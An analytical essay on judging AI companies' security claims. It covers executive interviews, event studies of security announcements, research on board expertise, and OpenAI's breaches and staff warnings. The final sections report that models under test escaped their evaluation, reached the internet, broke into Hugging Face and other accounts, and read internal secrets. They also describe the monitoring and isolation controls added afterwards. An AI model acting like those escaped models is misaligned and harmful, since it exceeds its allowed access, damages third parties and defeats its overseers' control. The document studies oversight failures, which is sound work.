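Despite the headline, VentureBeat did not interview anyone at OpenAI, and Matt Knight, then the company's head of security, does not appear in the article. The article instead uses an October 2023 blog post in which OpenAI wrote that it was "continuing to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" and did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside OpenAI and Microsoft. Those statements have the same evidential weight in the article as on OpenAI's own website, but readers may give them more credit when they appear beside a real interview.

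The best figure for Anthropic's security staff from this period came from a former employee. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), a February talk, he recalled that two people had once worked on security there part-time. The team had since grown to "a few dozen people" under Clinton and was due to double soon. VentureBeat had put the whole company at roughly 300 employees in December, so if "a few dozen" meant between 24 and 48, security staff made up roughly 8 to 16 percent of it. The estimate is loose because the speaker had left in 2022 and was giving an outsider's understanding. Still, he was arguing that the industry was falling behind, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the team's size.

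### Security chiefs on stage

Since then, the security heads of the leading companies have spoken in public fairly often, usually about security in general. *Securing the Black Box* (de la Garza, Knight and colleagues, 2024), a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z, discussed how language models were changing security. The guests were Knight, Clinton and Vijay Bolina, the CISO of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. The host, Joel de la Garza, had been chief security officer at Citigroup and knew what to ask, but he worked for a16z, and guests on an investor's podcast can expect friendlier treatment than a reporter would give them.

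Knight and Clinton met again in 2025 on a panel at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event. Sandra Joyce of Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks attackers, joined them. According to Conference Intel's *Shaping the Future of AI Security Through Collaboration*, the panel agreed that defenders were ahead of attackers for the moment and called for sustained investment in AI-based security tools. All three speakers' companies sell AI, so they had commercial reasons to recommend it, and their advice to customers doesn't show how much they spent on their own security.

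In August 2026, CyberWire (2026) published a conversation between Clint Gibler, OpenAI's cyber lead, and Robbie Winchester, an executive at SpecterOps. OpenAI had named SpecterOps the year before as a firm that simulates attacks on its systems, so Winchester's colleagues may know more about OpenAI's weaknesses than any other outsiders. But testers normally promise their clients confidentiality, and CyberWire presented the conversation as being about how AI can help defenders everywhere.

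Clinton was the most consistent of these speakers. In June 2026, two and a half years after the VentureBeat interview, he gave a talk on confidential computing, the kind of chip-based protection that OpenAI had proposed in May 2024. Clinton (2026) predicted that within two to five years AI models would catch security bugs before software reached its users, giving defenders a permanent advantage. If the weights of such a model leaked, he wrote in the talk's summary, "the advantage inverts overnight". Converge Digest reported his view that developers need hardware-based protection to run leading models safely in many different data centers. These statements make his priorities clear and would make a leak at Anthropic more embarrassing, but they don't show how many of Anthropic's own machines had the protection he recommended.

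Paul Nakasone appears to have given no interview about OpenAI's own defenses. When he joined the board, Vanderbilt University quoted him as looking forward to helping OpenAI make artificial general intelligence safe and beneficial. Dane Stuckey, who came from Palantir to be OpenAI's CISO, was hardly more specific when he wrote on X that it was "critical we meet the highest standards for compliance, trust, and security", according to SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO*. Almost any new security chief could have written that before learning how far the company was from meeting them.

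News about hiring gives outsiders a little more to check. The Stack reported that Anthropic had recruited Vitaly Gudanets, formerly head of cybersecurity at Netflix, as CISO and kept Clinton as his deputy. The company was also advertising jobs in incident response, cloud security and related work. Outsiders can count those advertisements and later look for people who list the jobs on their profiles. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relayed a report in November that OpenAI was hiring from the CIA. Unlike a director, an intelligence officer who joins the staff can work on security full time, though one hire is little evidence of the team's size.

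### Mark Chen's defense of OpenAI

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, faced much harder questions when he spoke to MIT Technology Review in London in September 2026. Two months earlier, news had broken that OpenAI's models had escaped a test and attacked the company Hugging Face, and more incidents had come to light since. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) described the attack as a loss of control. Chen ran the research teams whose tests had gone wrong, so he was defending his own record as well as the company's.

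Chen said "I do kind of reject the premise" that OpenAI's visible effects on the world show it is not training safe models (*Media Monitor*, 2026). His main argument, reported in a longer *Media Monitor* (2026) account of the interview, was that the hacks were accidents and that the known cases belonged to one cluster of activity in May and June. He said they involved the same few models and the same flawed testing procedures, which OpenAI had since dropped.

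This argument is better than it may sound. Suppose an escape is three times as likely at a company with weak controls as at one with strong controls. Four independent escapes would be 81 times as likely at the weak company, so an outsider who first gave OpenAI a 50 percent chance of having strong controls should lower that to about 1 percent. But if one bad procedure caused all four escapes, they count for about as much as a single escape, and the estimate should fall only to 25 percent. A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will also look worse, for a while, than one that never searches.

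Only OpenAI could confirm the cluster, because the dates, models and procedures are in its logs. It was still reviewing logs back to January 2026 when Chen spoke, so he could answer only for the cases it had found. Another escape, on September 20, fell outside the cluster and came weeks after OpenAI had introduced new safeguards. OpenAI said its systems flagged this one within 15 minutes, which would be a real improvement in detection. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had noticed models escaping in late May and let the evaluation continue. If so, the single cause is less comforting, because whoever decided to continue was partly at fault.

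Chen's most informative remarks were concessions. He said that OpenAI now treats training as insecure and had started monitoring every training run, with AI models reading the trained models' reasoning and people reviewing whatever is flagged. Evidently, some earlier runs were not monitored. He also said that falling far behind competitors for the sake of safety would be a "horrible strategy" and that OpenAI would not do it. That remark is easy to believe because it was unwelcome to the company's critics.

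The one figure he gave for resources was that OpenAI had moved between 5 and 10 percent of its computing power from training new models to safety work, especially monitoring. If the company spent, say, $20 billion a year on computing, the shift would be worth between $1 billion and $2 billion. A false claim would have been risky because the researchers who lost the computing power would know whether the shift happened. But outsiders had no better way to check it than they had to check the 20 percent that OpenAI once promised its superalignment team. The figure also covers all safety work, not just security. Monitoring a model may stop it from breaking out, but it does much less to stop a spy from copying its weights.

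### How many interviews give a number

Three of these interviews, with Amodei, Clinton and Chen, dealt at length with how a company protects or controls its own models. Only Chen's includes a figure for resources, a share of an undisclosed total that went mostly to monitoring. Clinton gave a figure for his own time, and Amodei gave one for what an attack should cost. None of the three interviews, as published or reported, includes a security budget or the size of a security team.

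## Studies of security announcements and board expertise in other industries

Outsiders can't compare an AI company's announcements with a record of how well its defenses held up. Researchers who study listed companies have a little more to work with, because they can compare thousands of annual reports and many dated announcements of security purchases and appointments with share prices and reported breaches. Share prices and reported breaches are still only indirect measures of security. A share price reflects what investors believe, and a count of reported breaches omits any break-in that a company missed or didn't disclose.

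### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news moved a company's share price. The price might have moved that day anyway, so the researcher first has to estimate what it would have done without the news. Szubartowicz and Schryen (2020), in *Timing in Information Security*, used a common formula called the market model:

*R* = α + β*R*ₘ

Here *R* is the percentage change in the share's price on a given day, and *R*ₘ is the percentage change in the S&P 500, the market index they used. β measures how strongly the share tends to move with the market, and α is the share's usual change on a day when the market is flat. They estimated α and β from 121 trading days that ended two days before the announcement. They then compared the formula's predictions with the share's actual changes on the day before the announcement, the day itself and the day after. They included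 the day before because news sometimes leaks.

Suppose α is 0.05 percent and β is 1.2. With invented price changes, the three days might look like this:

| Day | Market | Predicted for the share | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | +0.50% | +0.65% | +0.70% | +0.05% |
| Announcement | −1.00% | −1.15% | −0.20% | +0.95% |
| After | +0.20% | +0.29% | +0.50% | +0.21% |

The differences between the actual and predicted returns are called abnormal returns, and here they add up to 1.21 percent. The share price fell on the day of the announcement, but much less than the formula predicted. If the company is worth $10 billion, the news seems to have added about $121 million. One case is weak evidence because other news may have come out that week, so the researcher averages many cases and tests whether chance could explain the result.

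### What investors have rewarded

Chai, Kim and Rao (2011), in *Firms' information security investment decisions*, applied this method to announcements of security investment by companies on the US stock market between 1997 and 2006. Share prices rose more than expected after the announcements. The gains were larger for announcements made after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on corporate accounts and internal controls, and averaged up to 4.49 percent according to Szubartowicz and Schryen. But much else happened over that decade, including the collapse of internet shares, so the law may not explain the difference.

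Security investments that a company could exploit commercially earned higher stock returns than those meant to improve its own security. Investors seem to have been thinking about sales, since the opposite should have happened if share prices tracked security.

*How do information security announcements affect stock markets*, an introduction to these studies from BCS, the British professional body for computing, uses the appointment of a CISO as its example of good news. Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues tested this idea in *The Impact of CISO Appointment Announcements on the Market Value of Firms*, using 37 appointments of CISOs and similar security heads in several countries between 2012 and 2019. Shares gained about 0.8 percent on average over the three days measured. The sample is small, and share prices can't show how much the new security heads were allowed to spend.

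A gain of 0.8 percent is worth $80 million to a company valued at $10 billion, many times what a CISO costs. In terms of Spence's model, the gain from being believed far exceeds the cost of the signal for weak companies as well as strong ones, so a company with poor security has good reason to make the same appointment.

*An Empirical Investigation of the Economic Value of Information Security Management System* (2011), a doctoral thesis, found no market reaction when companies obtained an ISO security certificate, the kind OpenAI holds for its business products. Investors also reacted no differently to later breaches at certified companies than at uncertified ones. Another thesis, *The Market Value of Information System (IS) Security*, covered electronic banking from 2003 to 2010 and found that investors rewarded announcements about technology more than announcements about people. This finding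 fits poorly with the gains Ford and colleagues found, though the industries and years differ.

### A result that does not survive checking

Szubartowicz and Schryen studied whether investors distinguish between security measures already in place and those a company only plans, a question that also matters for reading AI companies' posts. Of the 63 announcements they collected from 2000 to 2017, 41 described completed measures and 22 described plans. They counted Royal Caribbean's appointment of a CISO as a plan, which is sensible because a new CISO has not yet changed anything. They also recorded whether each announcement came before or after a very large breach in the same industry, such as the one at the credit bureau Equifax in 2017.

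They reported that after such a breach, investors rewarded completed measures more than plans, and rewarded both more than before the breach. Their test divides each difference by its likely random error to give a t-score. In samples this small, a t-score must reach about 1.7 or 1.8 to count as significant. The last column below gives t-scores recalculated from the averages, standard deviations and sample sizes printed in the paper.

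| Comparison | Average abnormal returns | Reported t-score | Recalculated t-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a major breach, completed against planned | −1.8% and −1.5% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| After a major breach, completed against planned | 2.1% and 0.7% | 2.10 | 0.27 |
| Planned measures, after against before | 0.7% and −1.5% | 2.56 | 1.13 |
| Completed measures, after against before | 2.1% and −1.8% | 2.98 | 0.80 |

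The recalculation matches the paper's figures in the first row, which suggests that this is the right way to read the standard deviations. It doesn't match them in the other three rows, so some of the printed figures must be wrong. None of the recalculated scores is significant. The paper's regression is also inconsistent, with a p-value of 0.042 but a t-score that implies about 0.18. Only 14 of the announcements came after a major breach. One of the five sample announcements the paper prints is from Zoho, a private company with no share price to study. This study is poor evidence that investors prefer finished work to promises, though that is plausible.

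Even a flawless event study would measure investors' beliefs rather than a company's security, because investors can't inspect the company's network any more than its customers can. They may buy because they expect fewer break-ins or new contracts, or because they think other investors will be impressed. A fall in price doesn't mean that a measure failed, either. Szubartowicz and Schryen suggest that investors who see little danger regard security as a cost without a return, and such investors would sell even if the announced measure were excellent.

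### Pay plans that existed only on paper

Event studies of security announcements rarely check whether the company did what it announced. James Westphal and Edward Zajac checked this for executive pay, where public filings record both the promise and the payments. In *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994), they followed several hundred of the largest American companies over about two decades. Many had adopted plans that tied the chief executive's pay to long-term results, as shareholders wanted, but a substantial number of those companies then made little or no use of the plans. This symbolic adoption was more common at companies with powerful chief executives and at companies that had been performing badly.

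Their later study, *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), examined how the stock market responded. Share prices rose when companies adopted the plans, even at companies that did not go on to use them. Investors responded better when a company described the plan as serving shareholders' interests.

Pay is easier to check than security, because anyone could look up a year or two later whether the chief executive had received awards under the plan. Investors still rewarded companies for adopting plans that went unused. No filing shows whether a security committee got the staff it asked for, so a company that neglects its committee is less likely to be found out. The main weakness of the comparison is that an unused pay plan harms nobody at the company, whereas security staff will complain, and sometimes resign, if managers ignore them.

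### What companies write in their annual reports

Annual reports supply many more cases than press releases do. *Market Value of Voluntary Disclosures* (Gordon, Loeb and Sohail, 2010) compared 1,641 company-years with voluntary disclosures about information security with 19,266 without them. Disclosure was associated with a higher market value. However, a company scored a point in a category for providing any information, and the categories included possible vulnerabilities and actual breaches. A company that reported an attack by hackers could therefore count as a discloser just like one that described a new defense. Well-run companies may also be more valuable and more inclined to write about security, in which case disclosure itself adds nothing to their value.

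Berkman, Jona and colleagues (2018), in *Cybersecurity awareness and market valuations*, developed a newer measure for this kind of research, noting that the earlier one captured only whether disclosures existed. *SEC Cybersecurity Guidelines*, a study of the risk warnings that companies file, found that share prices generally fell when companies made new disclosures, apparently because investors took them as a warning. This result and that of Gordon, Loeb and Sohail can both be right, because they compared the values of different companies, whereas the later study followed what happened when a particular company issued new warnings.

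Only one of these studies compared what companies said with their later breaches. In *The Association between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk*, Wang, Rees and Kannan (2009) searched news reports from 1997 to 2008 and found 62 listed companies with a breach on a known date. They picked another 62 at random from companies with no reported breach. In the companies' annual reports, they found 77 passages on security risk, 43 of them published shortly before a breach. They used software to group the passages by shared words, then used the groups to predict which companies had been breached with a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions.

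The tree classified about 77 percent of the passages correctly, compared with 56 percent for guessing "breached" every time. Passages from companies without a breach tended to contain verbs such as "implement" and "prevent", while those from breached companies tended to contain nouns such as "disaster", "failure" and "loss". The 2013 journal version reported the same accuracy and concluded that "risk-mitigation themes" were associated with fewer later breach announcements.

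Among the 62 passages used to build the tree, 20 of the 27 from companies without a breach fell into the action group, compared with 7 of the 35 from breached companies. Action words are therefore about 3.7 times as likely if the company will not report a breach. This likelihood ratio is much higher than the 1.5 suggested earlier for OpenAI's June 2024 post. Companies that will report a breach are about 3.1 times as likely to write a passage without action words. But breached companies made up half the sample by design, and real breaches are rare. If 2 percent of companies report one in a year, a passage without action words should raise the estimate for its company to only about 6 percent.

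There are reasons to discount even this result. Wang, Rees and Kannan chose the number of word groups that gave the tree the fewest errors, which inflates its measured accuracy, and they tested it on only 15 held-out passages. They also drew the comparison companies at random instead of matching them by size, although large companies attract more attackers and reporters.

Counting verbs is also a crude way to identify action. The paper reprints a passage from Amazon's annual report for 2000 in which "prevent" appears three times, but only one use refers to what Amazon needed to do about interruptions. The other two describe how interruptions and viruses could stop Amazon from filling orders. A careful reader would learn more from Amazon's admission in the same passage that "We do not have backup systems or a formal disaster recovery plan" than from any count of verbs.

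Investors seem to have missed the difference in wording until a breach became public. Share prices showed no clear relation to the type of wording when the annual reports came out. After news of a breach, shares in companies that had disclosed risks without action words fell about 3.9 percentage points more than shares in companies that had used them, though this estimate rests on 26 cases.

Wang, Rees and Kannan doubted that managers would start adding action words for effect, because companies with bad news to disclose mainly want protection from lawsuits. Companies face less legal pressure when they write blog posts, so the action words in OpenAI's June post deserve less weight. The researchers also concede that some companies might disclose a lot while investing little, and that others might refuse to disclose heavy investment.

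### Directors with technical training

If technical directors make companies safer, companies that have them should suffer fewer breaches. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, a recent working paper, tests this on 3,811 American listed companies between 2010 and 2021. A director counts as an expert in the paper if they have a degree in information technology, so a general without one who had run a cyber command would count as a non-expert.

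Companies with a larger share of such directors reported fewer breaches caused by phishing (tricking staff into giving up passwords), misconfigured systems and unauthorized access. They did not report significantly fewer breaches overall, or fewer involving malicious software. The paper suggests that these directors improve training and habits more than technical defenses.

These results rest on very few cases. The data cover 22,106 company-years, and IT-trained directors held on average only 0.1 percent of board seats. If a typical board has ten members, about 220 company-years, or one in 100, included such a director. Phishing breaches occurred at a rate of 0.3 percent a year, so fewer than one would be expected by chance in those 220 company-years. The expected numbers for unauthorized access and wrong configuration are also below one. The paper's significant results may therefore reflect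 little more than the absence of one or two expected breaches.

### Why better oversight can look worse

Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches*, found that American companies with a technology committee on the board were more likely to report a breach in a given year between 2005 and 2014. Newly formed committees accounted for most of the link, which faded as committees grew older.

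One explanation is reverse causation, in which a breach leads a company to create a committee. Suppose 50 companies in a group of 1,000 suffer a breach and 20 of them respond by creating a committee, while only 19 of the other 950 create one. More than half of the companies with new committees will then have had a recent breach, although no committee caused one. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* found that companies were also more likely to add IT expertise to their boards after an attack. This would make expert boards look less secure, and so bias the results against the paper's main finding. The paper also measured expertise up to three years before the breaches, which helps to establish the order of events.

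It reports that companies which added expertise after an attack had fewer breaches later, and treats this as proof that the added expertise reduced breaches. But a company that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whoever joins the board. It will also have repaired the flaw that let the attackers in.

The other explanation is detection bias. Suppose two companies each suffer ten break-ins and report all the ones they find. If the first has poor monitoring and finds two, while the second finds eight, the second appears to have four times as many breaches. If the second company then improves its defenses and suffers only five break-ins, but still finds 80 percent of them, it reports four. That is twice as many as the first company reports, even though the second had half as many break-ins.

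Haislip, Lim and Pinsker (2017) studied S&P 1500 companies from 2005 to 2013 in *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*. They interpreted their results to mean that companies with a technology committee or a chief executive trained in IT were more likely to detect and report breaches.

The difference between young and mature committees fits both explanations. A committee set up after a breach will have that breach recorded in its first year or so, and a new committee that orders a thorough search may find intruders who have been there for some time. The difference also fits a third possibility, that committees need several years to improve security. To tell the three apart, researchers would need to know when each intruder got in, as well as when the company reported the breach.

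### The questions directors ask

For *Inexpert Supervision* (2026), Lowry, Vance and Vance conducted 41 interviews with 38 people: 20 directors, five of whom had worked in cybersecurity, and 18 executives and consultants who advise boards on it. Directors without that background took the subject seriously, and half of all the directors said they worried about becoming the next famous victim. But most of the experts described the directors' questions as superficial, such as "How are we doing?", or as reactions to the latest attack in the news.

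Many of these directors also relied on the CISO to teach them about the risks, the goals of the security program and even how to oversee it, so the CISO in effect helped set the standards by which the board judged the CISO's work. Expert directors and security executives thought that filtered or self-serving reports from CISOs were a serious problem, but directors without expertise were less likely to notice it. Lowry and colleagues concluded that such oversight is mostly symbolic, even when the directors sincerely believe in it and follow the same routines as experts. Unlike Westphal and Zajac's companies, which left a policy unused, these boards carry out their oversight but may still achieve little.

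The study has no data on breaches, so it can't show that the better questions led to better security. Its participants were recruited through recommendations from earlier ones. The people who said boards need more experts were mostly experts, who stand to gain from the demand. Non-expert directors, whose agreement would have been more convincing, generally thought that business experience and accepted good practice were enough. Harvard Business Review (2026) published a similar judgment, based on interviews with more than 75 directors and executives, that boards have become only marginally better at reducing cyber risk despite paying it more attention. It partly blamed boards for mistaking regulatory compliance for security.

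This disagreement was central to the SEC's rule on board expertise. The SEC proposed the rule in 2022, by analogy with companies' existing disclosures about financial expertise, and dropped it in 2023. Interviews that Lowry and colleagues published later give much more support to the SEC's view that managers do most security work than to its view that directors without specialist knowledge can oversee those managers well. New York's financial regulator took a middle course in 2023 by requiring the boards of companies it supervises to have "sufficient understanding" of cybersecurity to oversee it.

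Companies can still voluntarily disclose their directors' cybersecurity experience. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise* (2025), fewer than 15 percent of 1,000 randomly chosen listed companies disclosed a director with such experience. All 1,000 disclosed a financial expert, which the law had long encouraged.

### Applying the results to AI companies

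Nobody can run an event study on OpenAI, because its shares don't trade on an exchange. Anthropic's were due to start trading on November 19, 2026, so a researcher who wanted 121 days of ordinary trading before an announcement would have to wait until about May 2027, and would then have only one company to study. Still, if investors add tens of millions of dollars to a company's value for hiring a CISO, an AI company can expect customers and future shareholders to reward similar news, whether or not the company has invested more in security.

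Studies of reported breaches are a poor guide to the risk of model theft. They count incidents that companies disclosed or newspapers found, and attackers revealed many of these themselves, since criminals who lock a company's files for ransom have to tell the victim. A foreign intelligence service that copies model weights has good reason to stay silent, and the company's own copy keeps working. An AI company could therefore have no recorded breaches in a database like the one behind *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* even after someone stole its best model. The finding on phishing is somewhat more relevant, because state-backed thieves also trick employees, but training that works against routine fake emails may fail against a message written for one researcher.

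Detection bias matters more when thieves are skilled, since only a company with very good monitoring is likely to catch them. An AI company that reports a spy on its network may therefore be better defended than a rival that has never reported anything. Reverse causation applies too, although OpenAI's new committee came after a public quarrel over safety, not a known theft.

Of these studies, the interviews with directors probably apply best to AI companies, because they concern how people behave in meetings, which depends little on who the attacker is. Like directors elsewhere, an AI company's directors learn about its defenses mainly from the people who run them. OpenAI has Paul Nakasone on the committee that oversees security, and most listed companies don't disclose having a director with that kind of expertise. Such a director may not lead to more spending, however. *Corporate Cybersecurity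 Governance* found no increase in IT spending at companies with IT-trained directors.

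## Breaches, leaks and staff warnings compared with the announcements

OpenAI could choose what to publish about its security in 2024, but it could not control when a hacker would break in, what a dismissed employee would tell an interviewer, or which internal emails would reach a newspaper. Such events are the best outside check on its announcements, though they are much less useful for judging how much it invests in security.

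### Why counting breaches misleads

An OpenAI spokesperson has called the company one of the most targeted organizations in the world. If that is right, a break-in there doesn't prove that it underinvested in security. Suppose attackers make 200 serious attempts a year on a leading AI company, which blocks 99.5 percent of them, and four on a small software firm, which blocks 80 percent. The AI company has about a 63 percent chance of at least one break-in that year and the small firm about 59 percent, although any single attempt is 40 times more likely to succeed at the small firm.

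The absence of known breaches proves even less, because companies can keep breaches quiet. When OpenAI published its two security posts, created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and appointed Paul Nakasone, it had not told the public about a theft of its research secrets the year before.

A breach, leak or staff warning is more useful as evidence when it bears on a specific claim the company has made. If a company writes that its permissions expire, and an intruder gets in with one that is three years old, outsiders have specific evidence against that claim. They can also learn from how managers responded, including whom they told, how quickly they acted and what reasons they gave.

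### The 2023 intrusion

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024. The Star's reprint, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), cites two people familiar with the incident, who said the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

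OpenAI executives told staff about the hack at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board, according to Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents*. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. In their view, national security was not at stake either, since they took the hacker for someone acting privately and knew of no link to another country's government. OpenAI did not inform the FBI.

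OpenAI had no general duty to announce the theft, and many companies would have kept quiet for the same reason. Its judgment that the theft did not threaten national security is harder to defend, because a private individual can sell stolen secrets to a government, and the FBI is better placed than an AI company to find out whom a hacker works for.

The theft doesn't contradict OpenAI's post of June 2024, which described controls on the company's research supercomputers. The post listed "algorithmic secrets" among the things those machines had to protect, but employees had also been discussing such secrets in the forum. The post did not cover the forum, the one place where a thief was known to have succeeded, so it was not a full description of OpenAI's security.

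Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, told the Times, "We started investing in security years before ChatGPT." This may well be true, but it would be true whether OpenAI had invested a little or a lot.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

After the theft, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024, and he gave his version of events that June in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*.

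He said human resources gave him a formal warning after he took his concerns to the board, as Transformer reported in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. In interview excerpts published by NDTV, he also said the company's leaders were very unhappy that he had shared the memo, because the board had apparently "hassled leadership about security". He said OpenAI made clear when it fired him that the memo was a major reason.

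Aschenbrenner said OpenAI's other reason for firing him was a leak. He had sent three outside researchers a document he had written on the safety and security measures that future AI would require, and asked for their comments. OpenAI considered the contents sensitive, but he denied that they were.

The blogger thezvi cautioned at the time, in *OpenAI #8*, that this was only one side of the story, though OpenAI had let more than a week pass without answering. The same post mentions a third possible reason for the dismissal, Aschenbrenner's refusal to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign. OpenAI answered in the Times story in July, where spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, that they "did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

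The two sides therefore agree that Aschenbrenner complained about security and that OpenAI dismissed him, but they disagree about whether the complaint led to the dismissal. Each has a reason to prefer its own version. Being fired for a security memo reflects better on Aschenbrenner than being fired for a leak, and OpenAI can't easily admit to firing someone for warning about spies if it wants governments to trust it. The formal warning would show whether OpenAI objected to the memo when he sent it, but it wouldn't settle why the company fired him later.

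If Aschenbrenner was right about the board, an ordinary employee's memo led the directors to press the managers they usually rely on for information. If the managers then punished its author, other employees would have been less willing to write similar memos. Nakasone joined the board about two months later, and his expertise is less useful if employees who know about security weaknesses are afraid to tell him.

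### Criticism and announcements side by side

| Date | Criticism or departure | OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | | Post on secure infrastructure for future AI |
| May 14 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leave | |
| May 17 | Leike criticizes the company's safety culture | |
| May 28 | | Creation of the SSC |
| June 4 | Aschenbrenner's interview | |
| June 5 | | Post on the security of research systems |
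| June 13 | | Nakasone's appointment |
| Early July | The New York Times reports the 2023 intrusion | |

OpenAI published the May 3 post eleven days before the resignations, so it cannot have been a response to them. This counts against the view that OpenAI wrote about security only to repair its reputation after that month's quarrel. However, managers may have known that Sutskever and Leike were unhappy, and they certainly knew about the 2023 theft and Aschenbrenner's memo. The post could therefore have been a response to criticism that was not yet public.

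OpenAI is unlikely to have written its June 5 post in reply to Aschenbrenner's interview, although the post looks more like a reply because it came out the next day. The interview lasts five hours and 31 minutes, according to the listing in Metacast's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), and OpenAI would have had only a day to listen to it, draft a technical post with nine contributors and clear it for publication. At such short notice, it could at most have changed the publication date.

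Another reason to be careful with the table is that an announcement could easily have followed a criticism by chance. Of the 36 days from May 14 to June 18, 33 fell within two weeks after a criticism listed in the table, so an announcement on a randomly chosen day would have had a 92 percent chance of looking like a response. The timing is stronger evidence of a response for the SSC than for the other announcements, because the board could create a committee within days.

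### Tighter rules in 2025

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had overhauled its internal security. The company had already begun to restrict access, and it moved faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model that January. Under a practice called "tenting", employees could discuss certain projects only with colleagues the company had cleared for them. OpenAI kept some of its technology on offline computers, controlled entry to parts of its offices with fingerprint scans, and required explicit approval for internet connections. It had also hired more security staff and strengthened physical security at its data centers.

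Tenting addresses the kind of loss OpenAI suffered in 2023, when one forum held details of many projects. It also makes work harder for OpenAI's researchers, who can no longer ask whoever is nearby for help, so the company probably didn't adopt it only for show. This makes the report better evidence of investment than either of the 2024 posts, though it also included no budget.

Two points weaken it. OpenAI had claimed a year earlier that its research environment blocked outbound connections by default, so at least one of these measures was either old or was new only to other parts of the company. OpenAI's public complaint against DeepSeek was about distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Fingerprint scanners don't stop a competitor from doing that through an ordinary paid account.

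### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had also entered accounts at other companies. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the models also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets.

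OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes in unusual detail how the company responded to its own alarms. A monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity on June 27. On-call staff traced it to the models under test and decided the test did not have to stop. A month earlier, another team had seen models going online when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

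The June 2024 post had mentioned a "mosaic" of detection methods but withheld the details. The detection worked on June 27, so OpenAI's spending on it was not wasted. The decision that followed was the failure, and it depended on whether the people on call had the authority to interrupt a test, knew they had it, and thought their managers would support them. An outsider could not have learned this from a list of security tools.

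OpenAI later changed the rule, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026). Its most serious alerts now go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The rule could matter more than new hardware, even though it costs far less.

### The controls of 2024 and 2026

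The August post also lists security measures that OpenAI had added or was strengthening. Several cover the same subjects as the June 2024 post.

| Subject | June 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | "Least-privilege" access; expiry dates for sensitive resources | Fewer standing privileges |
| Outbound traffic | Blocked unless the destination is on an approved list | More controls to isolate risky programs from the internet |
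| Isolation of programs | Extra isolation for some higher-risk tasks | Stronger isolation for all programs that run code written by models or other untrusted code |
| Security records | Detection methods in place, details withheld | Collection and monitoring of logs still improving |
| Simulated attacks | Internal and external teams, and a penetration test | Investment in automated, continuous attacks by OpenAI's own models |

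Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access that its work requires. A standing privilege is one that remains in force whether or not anyone is using it. OpenAI must still have had standing privileges in 2026 to be able to reduce them. This is consistent with the earlier post, in which OpenAI promised expiry dates only for sensitive resources and allowed exceptions. But it suggests that the exceptions, or the resources OpenAI did not class as sensitive, mattered more than a reader in 2024 would have guessed.

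The incident comes closest to contradicting the claim about outbound traffic. In 2024, OpenAI wrote that its research environment blocked outbound traffic by default, although it also allowed exceptions to its controls. Two years later, its models got onto the internet without permission. OpenAI then added controls to prevent a compromised program from opening a path to the internet or other internal networks by itself, which implies that one could have done so before. Perhaps the 2024 block had acquired too many exceptions, didn't cover newer systems, or was weaker than OpenAI believed. OpenAI doesn't say which in either post.

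The change to OpenAI's isolation policy is easier to interpret. In 2024 the extra protection applied to "some" tasks, and outsiders could not tell how many. In 2026 OpenAI specified which kind of program must have it. Outsiders still can't inspect the systems, but an employee who sees such a program running without the protection now knows it breaks a published rule.

The comparison is still a poor measure of what OpenAI invested between the two dates. By 2026 the company was training different models on different systems, and a control that covered everything in 2024 could have covered much less after two years of rapid building. The threats had also changed. The earlier post was mainly about keeping people from taking model weights out, while the later one was also about guarding against capable models that OpenAI was deliberately running inside its own systems.

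If a barrier fails once in 10,000 attempts and each attempt is independent, a human intruder who tries 20 times has a 0.2 percent chance of getting through. If a thousand AI agents try 50 times each, the chance that at least one gets through is more than 99 percent. A barrier that was excellent in 2024 could therefore be useless in 2026 even if it had not weakened. Real attempts are not independent, since agents often repeat the same failed idea, but more attempts still make a breach more likely. OpenAI could have invested heavily in security for two years and still have defenses that lagged behind its models' ability to breach them.

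That is a reason not to treat the incident as proof of neglect, but it does less to excuse OpenAI's decision on June 27 to continue the test when it had the evidence.

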